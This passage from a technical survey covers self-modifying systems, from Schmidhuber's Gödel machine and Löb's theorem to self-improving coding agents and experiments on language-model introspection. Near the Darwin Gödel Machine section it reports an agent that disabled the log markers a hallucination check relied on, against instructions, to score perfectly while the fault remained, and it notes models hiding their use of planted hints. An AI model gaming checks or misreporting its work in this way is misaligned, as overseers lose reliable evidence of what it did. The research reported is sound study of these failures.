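The machine is also reflective about its software. Unlike the machine code that overwrote cell 40, a proof technique reads the bits of p as a program and uses the hardware axioms to derive what they will do. The processor runs those same bits, so rewriting them changes what the machine does. The list of theorems lacks this downward link, since adding a theorem about a memory cell doesn't change the cell.

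### What the machine has to prove

`check()` accepts only a *target theorem*, which has the form

u(state at t₁ with `switchbit` = 1) > u(state at t₁ with `switchbit` = 0)

If `switchbit` is 1, `switchprog` runs. If it is 0, p keeps running and looking for other rewrites. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. `check()` confirms that enough time remains, sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed, and transfers control to `switchprog`.

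The proof only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the brief time the change takes. In another of his examples, the machine earns rewards by pressing a lever, but its original problem solver begins with a very long set-up phase. A short proof could show that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. If nothing else ever brings a reward, the machine may also delete its proof searcher, because running it takes time away from pressing the lever.

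Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite made this way is "globally optimal", provided that the utility function can be written formally and the axioms are consistent. This follows because the machine continues to search if it leaves `switchbit` at 0, so the utility of that option already includes any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose rewrite A would bring a small gain now but prevent the machine from finding a much better rewrite B next week. The target theorem for A is then false, and the machine should wait. If A leaves the search for B intact, the machine can adopt A first.

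"Globally optimal" has a narrow meaning here. The theorem compares running `switchprog` now with waiting for what this particular searcher would find, not with all possible programs. A mediocre rewrite can therefore be optimal in this sense if the searcher would never find an excellent program.

Consistency is also too weak a condition, because consistent axioms can still be false. For the theorem to hold for the real machine, the axioms that a proof uses must be true of that machine and its environment.

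### When the axioms misdescribe the machine

Suppose that, according to the axioms, addition and multiplication each take one step, but the real processor needs 40 steps for a multiplication. The searcher can then prove that replacing five additions with one multiplication saves time. The proof follows from the axioms and `check()` accepts it, but the machine becomes slower.

Introspection could reveal the mistake, because `state2theorem` lets the machine read the clock before and after a multiplication and record as a theorem that 40 steps went by. However, this theorem contradicts the axiom, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. The searcher could then prove a target theorem for any `switchprog`, including one that erases the machine. A hardware fault that flips a single bit could have the same effect if the axioms rule out such faults.

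Schmidhuber notes that real hardware makes errors and suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should reason about its hardware using probabilities. If the axioms give an event a probability below 1, the machine can observe that the event didn't happen without contradicting them. This removes the worst danger, but the machine can still make a harmful change if its probabilities are badly wrong.

### Good changes that it cannot prove

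Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. The machine must therefore ignore some improvements even with unlimited time. Schmidhuber adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine will never prove any target theorem.

In practice, the time that proofs take is likely to matter more. Suppose the machine has a subroutine that tests whether an even number is the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, says that every even number above 2 is such a sum. If the conjecture is true, the machine could replace the subroutine with one that always answers yes. A machine with a limited memory and lifetime only needs the conjecture to hold for the numbers it can handle, and could prove that by testing them all. But the tests would take far more time than the new subroutine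 could ever save.

The search for a proof can also take a long time. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each technique a share of the time in proportion to its probability, and each instruction in the technique divides that probability by the number of instructions in the language. If the language has ten instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the search may take around 10²⁰ times as long as running that technique alone. This factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, so Schmidhuber can call the search optimal in its order of complexity. He expects the machine to reduce such factors by rewriting its searcher, but the original searcher has to find the first rewrite.

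The machine also can't adopt a change just because it has worked well so far. It can record past results as theorems, but it needs axioms about the environment to prove that the results will continue. Schmidhuber's earlier *success-story algorithm* needed no such proofs. It measured the rewards that followed each self-modification and undid those that had not led to faster gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent coding agent, also relies on tests instead of proofs.

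### Löb's theorem and trusting a successor

Rewriting the proof searcher raises a further problem, because the new searcher will act on its own proofs. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the old machine from inferring, from their shared axioms and rules, that anything its successor proves must be true.

Let T be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for the sentence "T proves φ", expressed in arithmetic. Löb's theorem states:

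If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway. If T could prove this implication for every sentence φ, it could prove it for 0 = 1. It would then prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to its own provability. One can construct it with the same self-reference that makes a quine work, so that T proves

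ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)

Now suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. T can reason about its own proofs. If ψ has a proof, then so does □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to it. If ψ has a proof, T can also prove that it has one, which gives a proof of □ψ. Combining the two gives a proof of φ. So T proves □ψ → □φ.
2. Together with the assumption □φ → φ, this means that T proves □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
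4. T can verify this proof, so it proves □ψ. With step 2, it proves φ.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to agents that build successors. Suppose a parent acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and wants to build a successor with the same rule. It can't predict every action the successor will choose, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both reason in T, the parent can't prove this guarantee. The parent could prove it in a stronger theory, but then each successor must use a weaker theory than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the *Löbian obstacle*.

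Loosening the requirement can create the opposite problem. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) credits Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares with showing that agents of this kind face either the Löbian obstacle or the *procrastination paradox*. In the paradox, an agent must eventually press a button, but may wait whenever it can prove that its successor will ensure that the button gets pressed. If every agent in the line can prove this about the next one, they all wait and none of them ever presses the button.

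Schmidhuber writes that proving a target theorem automatically proves that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects. That is correct whenever such a proof exists, but Löb's theorem makes some of these proofs hard to get. One example is the rewrite that makes the searcher twice as fast. If the time saved goes to the problem solver, the machine can prove a benefit without assuming that any future proof is correct. If the benefit is supposed to come from finding other rewrites sooner, the machine has to prove that those rewrites will be good. It can use only the fact that the searcher will have proved them good, and Löb's theorem prevents it from assuming in general that whatever the searcher proves is true.

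### Steunebrink's attempt to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked on implementing the Gödel machine. *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) describes possible versions of it. When Muehlhauser interviewed Steunebrink for *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), the machine was still unfinished, but Steunebrink had built a reflective programming system for it called Sleight.

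Sleight translates programs from Scheme into its own code and runs them on a *virtual machine*, a program that acts as a processor. A running program can inspect and change its call stack and all its variables. Because Sleight keeps code in variables, the program can also read and change its own source.

Steunebrink wanted the Gödel machine to be able to examine itself at any time. A system that can adjust its settings only at two o'clock each night has full access to them, but no control over when to use that access. Sleight therefore divides a program's work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave about 50 million chances per second to interrupt the program.

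By default, Sleight pauses a process while another part of the program inspects it. It can also let the process continue, so that a program can observe how inspecting its own call stack changes the stack. Steunebrink thought this would be difficult for automated provers, which usually assume that the data they reason about does not change. A prover inside a Gödel machine has to reason about running code that includes itself.

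In Sleight, Steunebrink used one interpreter with a metacontinuation, as in Brown, and called the result a "reflective bungalow". He avoided a tower of interpreters like 3-Lisp's because, he argued, a tower without a top has no foundation for its rules.

He considered the technical problem of allowing self-inspection at any time to be solved. The next task was to write Sleight's own rules into a program running on Sleight, so that the prover could reason about them. He told Muehlhauser that these rules were very simple, but that Löb's theorem might still be an obstacle.

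Steunebrink also mentioned that a process can easily cripple itself but can't crash the virtual machine. This protection depends on the process being unable to modify the virtual machine. For a Gödel machine running on Sleight, the virtual machine would take the place of the hardware, even though it is also software.

### Koch's case for a fixed core

Like Sleight's virtual machine, the implicit interpreter of 3-KRS is a core that programs can't reach. Koch argues in *What does a system modify when it modifies itself?* (March 2026) that every self-modifying system must have such a core at any given time.

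He starts with a system whose state x changes according to a fixed rule. To make the system self-modifying, he adds the process p that governs its behaviour to what can change:

(xₜ₊₁, pₜ₊₁) = F(xₜ, pₜ)

F now determines both the next state and the next process, but F stays the same. One could add a second rule that changes F, but then that rule would be fixed, and changing it would require a third. Koch concludes that something must remain fixed at each moment, though it need not always be the same thing. For example, two procedures could take turns rewriting each other, with each staying unchanged while it rewrites the other.

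Koch arranges a system's rules in levels, from those that produce its behaviour up to the standard it uses to judge changes. He also distinguishes three sets of rules. The *effective* rules actually govern the system. The *represented* rules are those it represents, perhaps inaccurately. The *causally accessible* rules are those it can change. In the terms used for the cache program, changing an accessible rule is intercession. If the system makes the change through a representation of the rule, it is also using reflection.

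Neither of the last two sets has to contain the other. A neural network in training changes the numbers that determine its behaviour without representing them as rules. A person could use a brain scan to learn the strength of a connection between nerve cells and still have no way to change it.

Koch distinguishes four regimes by the highest level that a system can change:

1. It changes none of its rules, like a spinal reflex.
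2. It changes only its lowest-level rules, as in simple conditioning or the ordinary training of a neural network.
3. It changes higher rules, including how it learns, but not its ultimate standard. A person in a card-sorting test does this when she notices that sorting by colour no longer works and tries another rule.
4. It can represent and revise the standard itself, as people do when they reconsider their values.

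Koch's definition of the fourth regime requires that a system's standard be both represented and causally accessible. He thinks this regime has hardly begun in AI and places the Gödel machine in the third. That placement is questionable, because the Gödel machine appears to meet his definition of the fourth. It represents its utility function in an axiom and can replace that function. Schmidhuber requires only that the new function be provably better according to the old one.

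Koch also moves too quickly from the mechanism of change to the standard for judging it. The regress shows that some F must carry out each change, but not that F contains the system's goal. In the Gödel machine, the two are separate. Schmidhuber also uses the letter F, for the "hardwired" function by which the processor turns each state into the next. The utility function is part of p, which the machine can rewrite.

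### Perrier's limits on self-description

Perrier argued in April 2026 that the part of a system that makes a change must stay unmodified at least while making it. In Perrier's view, the Gödel machine meets this requirement by keeping fixed the background against which it proves that a change is beneficial. Perrier also cites earlier research finding that anyone building a real Gödel machine must either add evaluators of evaluators endlessly or declare one evaluator fixed.

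Perrier then asks what happens when a system changes the tests it uses to describe itself. Suppose the cache program calls itself "nearly full" whenever it holds more than 200 entries. It now holds 220, so it describes itself as nearly full, and then it raises the threshold to 300. The old description still reads "nearly full", but a new one would not, so the result depends on whether the program describes itself before or after the update.

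In the mathematics, U stands for the update, D for the tests and R for the self-description. The expression [U, D] means UD − DU, which is zero if the order of the two operations makes no difference. If R is built from D and parts whose order relative to U doesn't matter, then

[U, R] = A₁[U, D]B₁ + A₂[U, D]B₂ + …

where the As and Bs depend on how R uses D. So if the update interferes with the tests, it generally interferes with the self-description too, unless the terms cancel out. Perrier infers that such a system has no unconditional identity over time. Whether it counts as the same system depends on which of its features one decides to hold fixed.

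The equation supports the point about descriptions better than the claim that something must stay unmodified. Perrier defines a fixed background for the update U as anything that can be applied before or after U with the same result. Swapping U with itself changes nothing, so by this definition the update counts as its own background. The claim that the modifying part must stay unmodified comes from the informal argument about what modification is.

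### Three meanings of "fixed"

Schmidhuber means that no software in the Gödel machine is permanently protected. Koch and Perrier mean that something must stay unchanged during each modification. These claims are compatible, because a proof searcher can remain unchanged while it approves a rewrite that then deletes it. Maes's kernel, by contrast, is a part that the system can't make explicit and modifiable, however long it runs.

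| Part | While the machine approves one rewrite | Over the machine's life |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms and utility function | Fixed, because the proof depends on them | Can change |
| Proof searcher and `check()` | Fixed until `switchprog` takes over | Can change or disappear |
| Processor and clock | Fixed | `switchprog` can't rewrite them |
| Virtual machine, if the Gödel machine runs on Sleight | Fixed | Fixed for the programs running on it |

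The last two rows contain a kernel of the kind Maes described. Schmidhuber's claim avoids it by applying only to software and treating the processor as given. On Sleight, the claim would hold only if the virtual machine counted as hardware. (Schmidhuber does allow the machine to improve its hardware. He imagines one that expects to live for 100 years and spends ten of them building a faster computer, but the processor it starts with still has to run the program that plans this.)

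The original utility function can still influence the machine after a rewrite deletes it. Suppose the function counts solved problems, and evaluating it exactly takes an hour a day. The machine may replace it with a quick approximation if it can prove that it will solve more problems that way. The machine then uses the approximation to judge the next rewrite, but it adopted the approximation only because doing so scored higher under the original function.

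## Coding agents that rewrite their own source code

The Gödel machine may change itself only after finding a proof, and such proofs are hard to find. Since 2024, researchers have built agents that rewrite their own code without a proof. A benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) shows whether the new version does better.

An agent of this kind has two parts, a language model and a *scaffold*. The language model is a neural network that reads and produces text. Its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine what it computes, stay the same while the agent rewrites its code. The scaffold is the ordinary code that gives the model prompts, tools and memory. For example, if the model writes a request to open a file, the scaffold opens the file and adds its contents to the text the model reads next. The scaffold is usually a folder of Python files, so an agent that can edit Python files can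 edit its own scaffold.

### The Gödel Agent patches its running code

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, let a language model read and change the Python program that was calling it. The program has a part that solves tasks, π, and a part that improves the program, I. In most earlier designs, I stayed fixed while it improved π. Here each step can rewrite both:

πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

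The score of the current version is r, and the goal, which the prompt states in words, is g. Koch argued that something must stay fixed during every change. The language model and the Python interpreter, which carry out each version of I, could be examples.

The agent starts with four actions:

- `self_inspect` reads the agent's current code and variables from memory. This is introspection.
- `interact` runs the current version on test problems and returns its score. This measures the agent's behaviour without reading its state.
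- `self_update` replaces code in the running program, possibly including the code of the improving part. This is intercession.
- `continue_improve` calls the improving part again. It changes no code, but it is the point at which a new version of the improving part starts to run.

`self_update` works by monkey-patching, the kind of assignment that gave the Python cache a new `limit` method. A Python call already in progress keeps running its old code, so a main loop that never ended would never switch to a new version of itself. Yin and colleagues therefore made the main function call itself, so each new call uses the latest code.

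In the experiments, GPT-4o wrote the changes and the weaker GPT-3.5 answered the test questions. On MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, the agent scored 64.2%, compared with 28.0% for the method it started from and 53.4% for Meta Agent Search, a system that cannot change the part of itself that makes improvements. On three other benchmarks, the two systems scored within 1.5 points of each other. Without the restriction to GPT-3.5, the agent scored 90.6% on MGSM, mostly by calling stronger models.

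Because the agent could change any of its code, it sometimes found a different kind of solution. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve its prompt for this game, the agent replaced the prompt with an ordinary search program, which solved every puzzle.

Patching a running program is risky. In 100 runs on MGSM, performance dropped temporarily in 92, and the final version was worse than the original in 14. Four runs stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself and could no longer repair it.

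### How the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a new agent

Zhang, Hu and colleagues avoided this danger in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) by having agents edit copies of themselves. Their system, the DGM, keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly picks one to produce a modified child. The archive begins with a single agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in Python projects. The DGM ran for 80 iterations of four steps each.

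**Choosing a parent.** The DGM picks parents at random, with probabilities in proportion to a weight:

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the share of test problems that agent i solved, and nᵢ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor is larger for agents that solved more problems, and the second is larger for agents with fewer such children. For example, an agent that solved 50% and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solved 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so the DGM is slightly more likely to pick it. Every agent without a perfect score has some chance of being picked.

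According to an appendix, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, analyses the parent agent's logs, although the paper's main text describes the parent as doing this itself. o1 receives the parent's source code, the log of a task the parent failed, the parent's attempted solution, and the hidden tests with their results. It then chooses one general improvement and writes it up as a software issue for the parent. If o1 counts as part of the system, the system is reading records of its own past behaviour. The parent alone has only a self-description, supplied by o1.

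The parent agent treats the issue like any other programming task, except that the code to change is a copy of its own. In one edit, an agent removed the command for overwriting a whole file and added one that replaces an exact piece of text. The new command makes the change only if that text occurs exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error. The agent also wrote tests for it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine first tests each child, a modified version of an existing agent, on 10 SWE-bench tasks to check that it can still edit code. About half of the children could, and the system discarded the rest. A child that passes attempts 50 more tasks. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and is among the two best agents in the archive, it attempts another 140. A child that works but scores lower than its parent still enters the archive. The best agent in the SWE-bench run descended from two versions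 that had scored lower than their parents.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks tested, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent scored higher, 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that had guided the search. The starting agent did equally well on those 50 tasks and on the full benchmark, so the best agent's higher score on the 50 probably arose because the search selected an agent that happened to suit them.

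Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Only the starting agent makes edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

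The third row removes self-modification in the strict sense, because the starting agent makes all the edits to other agents' code. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the improvement did not require agents to get better at making these edits. Removing the archive reduced the gain far more, because one bad edit then held back every later version.

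Some of the difference between the full system and the versions without self-modification or without the archive may come from extra computation. A run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the other versions cost about $10,000 each. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The SWE-bench scores are meaningful only as relative gains. The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a filtered version that OpenAI published in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests rejected correct solutions. Comparing the first and last agents is still informative because both were tested on the same flawed benchmark, but a score of 50% does not mean that an agent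 can fix half of the problems programmers report.

The gains carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting scaffold solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot using o3-mini helped other models very little. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, it raised the score from 32.0% to 33.3%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but the second result hardly supports this.

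### Which agent should make the next edit

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) used a simpler rule at about the same time. In its system, SICA, the best agent so far always makes the next edit. That agent looks through the archive of earlier agents and their results, identifies an improvement, and implements it in a copy of the code.

"A Self-Improving Coding Agent" claims that SICA is the first full coding agent to improve itself. It argues that the Gödel Agent doesn't qualify because that agent has special tools for changing small parts of itself and was tested on reading, maths and science instead of programming. This objection concerns the Gödel Agent's range as a programmer. The Gödel Agent has more direct access to its own running code than SICA does.

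SICA defines "best" by a utility function that combines the score with cost and time:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Cost counts up to $10 and time up to 300 seconds, after which the system stops the agent and halves its utility. Over 15 iterations, at a cost of about $7,000, the share of tasks solved in a sample of 50 from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The score fell from 47% at iteration 9 to 27% at iteration 13, just before the peak. Robeyns and colleagues note that the five-minute limit had lowered the first agent's score, and that much of the early gain came from faster file editing. SICA improved little on two benchmarks of hard maths and science questions, which the underlying model already answered well.

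SICA also performs introspection while an agent works. Every 30 seconds, a second language-model process called the *overseer* reads a record of which sub-agents are running, what they have written and which tools they have used. If an agent keeps repeating itself without making progress, the overseer can send it a message or cancel it, which is intercession in a running process. The overseer's code is part of the scaffold, so SICA can edit it too.

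A coding agent that scores well can have descendants that score poorly. Suppose agent A solves 45% of the tasks but its descendants average 20%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 40%. Selection based on each agent's own score would favor A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, would usually select B. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it combines the results of all of an agent's descendants into a measure called *clade-level metaproductivity*. (In biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants.) For each clade, the machine keeps a probability distribution over possible success rates. It draws a random value from each distribution and extends the clade with the highest draw. Clades with few results have wide distributions, so they sometimes have the highest draw too.

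Metaproductivity comes closer to what Schmidhuber required, because his target theorem also accounts for later rewrites. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true metaproductivity of every agent would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so in practice the machine can only estimate it.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

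In the DGM, people wrote the instructions for diagnosing failures, and no agent can change them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes this fixed step as a bottleneck. The DGM can still get better at improving itself, because its test tasks and its self-modifications both involve programming. If the test tasks were to write poems, an agent could get better at them without getting better at editing its code.

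Adding another agent to improve the diagnosis would only lead to the regress Koch described. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues instead put everything below the outer search into one program, which they call a *hyperagent*. It contains a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which modifies the program. The meta agent receives the location of the source code, the results of earlier agents and the number of iterations left. It may change any part of the code, including its own.

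This system, DGM-Hyperagents, did about as well as the original DGM on Polyglot, although nobody had tailored it to programming. It also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots. During these runs, the meta agents gained features such as persistent memory and a record of performance over time.

The evidence that the editing itself improved comes from a transfer experiment. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics and had them produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. The hyperagents remained effective, and almost all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the task agent.

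In 2024, the Gödel Agent could already rewrite the part of itself that makes improvements. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups hyperagents with it because both can do this. Hyperagents also keep an archive and apply edits to copies, so a faulty meta agent doesn't end the whole run.

In the main experiments, the system could not change the tests or the rule for choosing parents, both of which people designed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report only preliminary results on letting the system improve how it chooses parents. They state that their results do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. Other researchers have begun to let the tests change. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) cites the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators evolve together.

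### What each system can reach

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) divides the DGM into state that it can change (the agents' code and the archive) and outside resources such as the language model and test feedback. A similar division works for the other systems. None of the systems can change the model's weights, so the table omits the weights.

| System | Can read | Can change | Out of reach |
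|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel Agent | Its running code and variables, and its scores | Its own running code, including the improving part | The Python interpreter |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its source files and a report on a failed task | A copy of its source files | The diagnosis, the choice of parents and the scoring |
| SICA | Its source files, earlier agents and their results, and a live record of its activity | A copy of its source files; the overseer can also stop running agents | The rule that the best agent makes the next edit |
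| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The results of each agent's descendants, which the search uses | Copies of its agents' code | The search procedure |
| DGM-Hyperagents | Its source files, earlier agents and their results | A copy of its source files, including the meta agent | The choice of parents and the scoring |

### Is editing a copy intercession?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines self-modifying code as programs that alter their own instructions while running. The Gödel Agent fits this definition, but a parent in the DGM does not, because it edits a copy of itself, finishes its run and stays in the archive unchanged. The edited copy, its child, starts later as a different program. Von Neumann's three-unit machine similarly gave its offspring a fourth unit without adding one to itself.

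Both tests for causal connection show that a parent's source files are only a self-description during a single run. Patching the running parent in memory would leave the files unchanged, and if someone edited the files instead, the parent would continue with the code it had already loaded.

When an agent in SICA edits its own source code, the running program doesn't change. If the agent writes a better search tool and then uses its search tool, it gets the old one. Robeyns and colleagues therefore instruct the overseer, in its prompt, to interrupt any agent that tests an edit this way and have it start a new agent or write a test script.

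Over several generations, however, the DGM's changes do count as intercession by the whole system, although no single agent changes itself. The DGM is a process that can run for two weeks, and its state includes the agents in the archive. When a child becomes a parent, its edited code determines how the DGM writes the next child, so the DGM has changed how it operates. This does not happen in the version where only the starting agent makes edits, because those edits improve the agents that solve tasks but never change the agent that does the editing.

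Working on copies limits the damage from mistakes. When a DGM child can't edit code, the system discards it and uses another parent, whereas a bad patch can end a Gödel Agent's run. But an edit can't help with the task in progress, because the child starts without its parent's variables or unfinished work. Live-SWE-agent, a system from 2025, edits its scaffold while it works on a software problem. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it mainly changes its own tools.

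### Tests in place of proofs

Unlike Schmidhuber's target theorem, a benchmark score only measures how one finished agent did on a sample of tasks. But tests can support changes that nobody could prove useful. For example, whether a new search tool helps an agent depends on how its language model responds to the tool, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that this can't be derived in advance. Löb's theorem is no obstacle either, because the parent agent doesn't have to guarantee that its child's later edits will be good.

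In place of that guarantee, the DGM assumes that an agent that solves programming tasks better will also edit itself better. The Huxley-Gödel Machine replaces part of this assumption by measuring how an agent's descendants perform, but these measurements also come from benchmarks. As *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) observes, gains on a benchmark don't establish that an agent is safe, or that it has improved at anything the benchmark leaves out.

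The DGM has to run a child agent to find out what it does, so its tests come later than a proof would. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore ran all agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and kept a record of every change.

A test also measures only what its designers put into the formula, and the formula can reward behavior they didn't intend. Under SICA's utility function, an agent that solves a problem but uses the full $10 and almost 300 seconds scores about 0.5, nearly the same as the 0.5 it would get for giving up immediately at no cost.

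An agent can raise its score by interfering with the measurement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the DGM to try to correct a fault in which the language model wrote out a made-up tool call and result without using the tool. Their check relied on markers that the scaffold added to the log whenever a tool really ran. One agent reduced the fault by legitimate means and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another changed the logging so that the check had nothing to detect, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone, and scored a perfect 2 although the fault remained.

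The check worked as written, but the log no longer contained the information the check relied on, much as a wrong axiom about multiplication could lead the Gödel machine to a false conclusion. The agents could neither see nor edit the checking code, which was part of the DGM's fixed core, but the code that produced the log was outside that core. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues let agents see the checking code, the agents cheated in this way more often.

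## Language models reporting on their own internal states

Coding agents read and rewrite the scaffold around a language model. A user can also ask the model itself how it works, and it will answer fluently whether or not anything inside it supports the answer. Its training text is full of people describing how they think, so what it says about itself could be introspection or a self-description learned from text, like the cache program's manual.

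A language model breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of *layers*. At every layer it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. The activations depend on the text, while the model's weights stay the same, so introspection on the model's current state while the model is running would have to read the activations.

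### How a model explains its own addition

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They replaced part of the model with an approximation made of *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and followed how the features influenced one another. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other finds the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

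When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found a different one inside the model. They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through adjustments to its weights that made its answers more accurate, but nothing in this training required the explanation to match the method.

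The tracing works on an approximation of the model, and the researchers say it gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. However, they checked the last-digit path by experiment. The model also uses this path to work out a journal's year of publication in a citation. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

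Models' explanations of their answers also leave out information the models used. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers planted hints about the answer in prompts and found that models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning.

A correct explanation doesn't prove that a model is introspecting. A model may describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, simply because it was trained to. To find out whether a report depends on the model's state, one has to change the state and check whether the report changes too, a procedure called the upward test.

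### Concept injection

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran such a test on nine Claude models, using a method called *concept injection*. For the concept "bread", it works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread, called a *concept vector*.
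2. Give the model a prompt that has nothing to do with bread. The prompt explains that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. While the model processes the end of this prompt and writes its reply, add the concept vector to the activations in one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength.
4. Compare the reply with those from control trials, in which nothing is added.

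The prompt never mentions the injected concept, so the model can't identify it from the text. In one trial, Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1, which replied that there appeared to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. The model reported the injection before it had written anything about loudness, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

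Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials, Lindsey saw no false positives from any of the production models.

The best layer for injection was about two thirds of the way through the model. Injections in later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without reporting an injected thought. Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, and very high strengths made the replies incoherent. The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model succeeded in only 9 of 100 trials.

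When Lindsey injected the vectors during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, yes answers did not increase, which suggests that the vectors don't simply make the model more likely to say yes. The detection rate was still 18% when the prompt let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing. This prompt tested whether the model claims to detect a thought only because that is the easiest way to write about an injected concept such as bread.

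However, the result depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

### What a report must satisfy

Lindsey requires an introspective report to meet four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the report describes the state correctly.
- **Grounding:** the report depends causally on the state, so it would change if the state were different.
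- **Internality:** this influence does not pass through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model represents the fact that it is in this state before reporting it.

Grounding is another name for the upward link. The fourth criterion excludes cases in which the state only directly influences the model's wording. For example, an injection that makes a model likely to write "love" could lead it to complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word. The sentence would be accurate, but the model could produce it without first registering the thought.

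Lindsey claims only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it would make the model answer "yes, I detect something". Producing that answer seems to require an extra step.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that, without asking it to look for injected thoughts. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the bread vector into the activations that preceded the word, the model more often claimed that it had meant to write it, and made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations. Its claim to have meant the word was false, because Lindsey had altered those activations, and the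 model had no way to tell.

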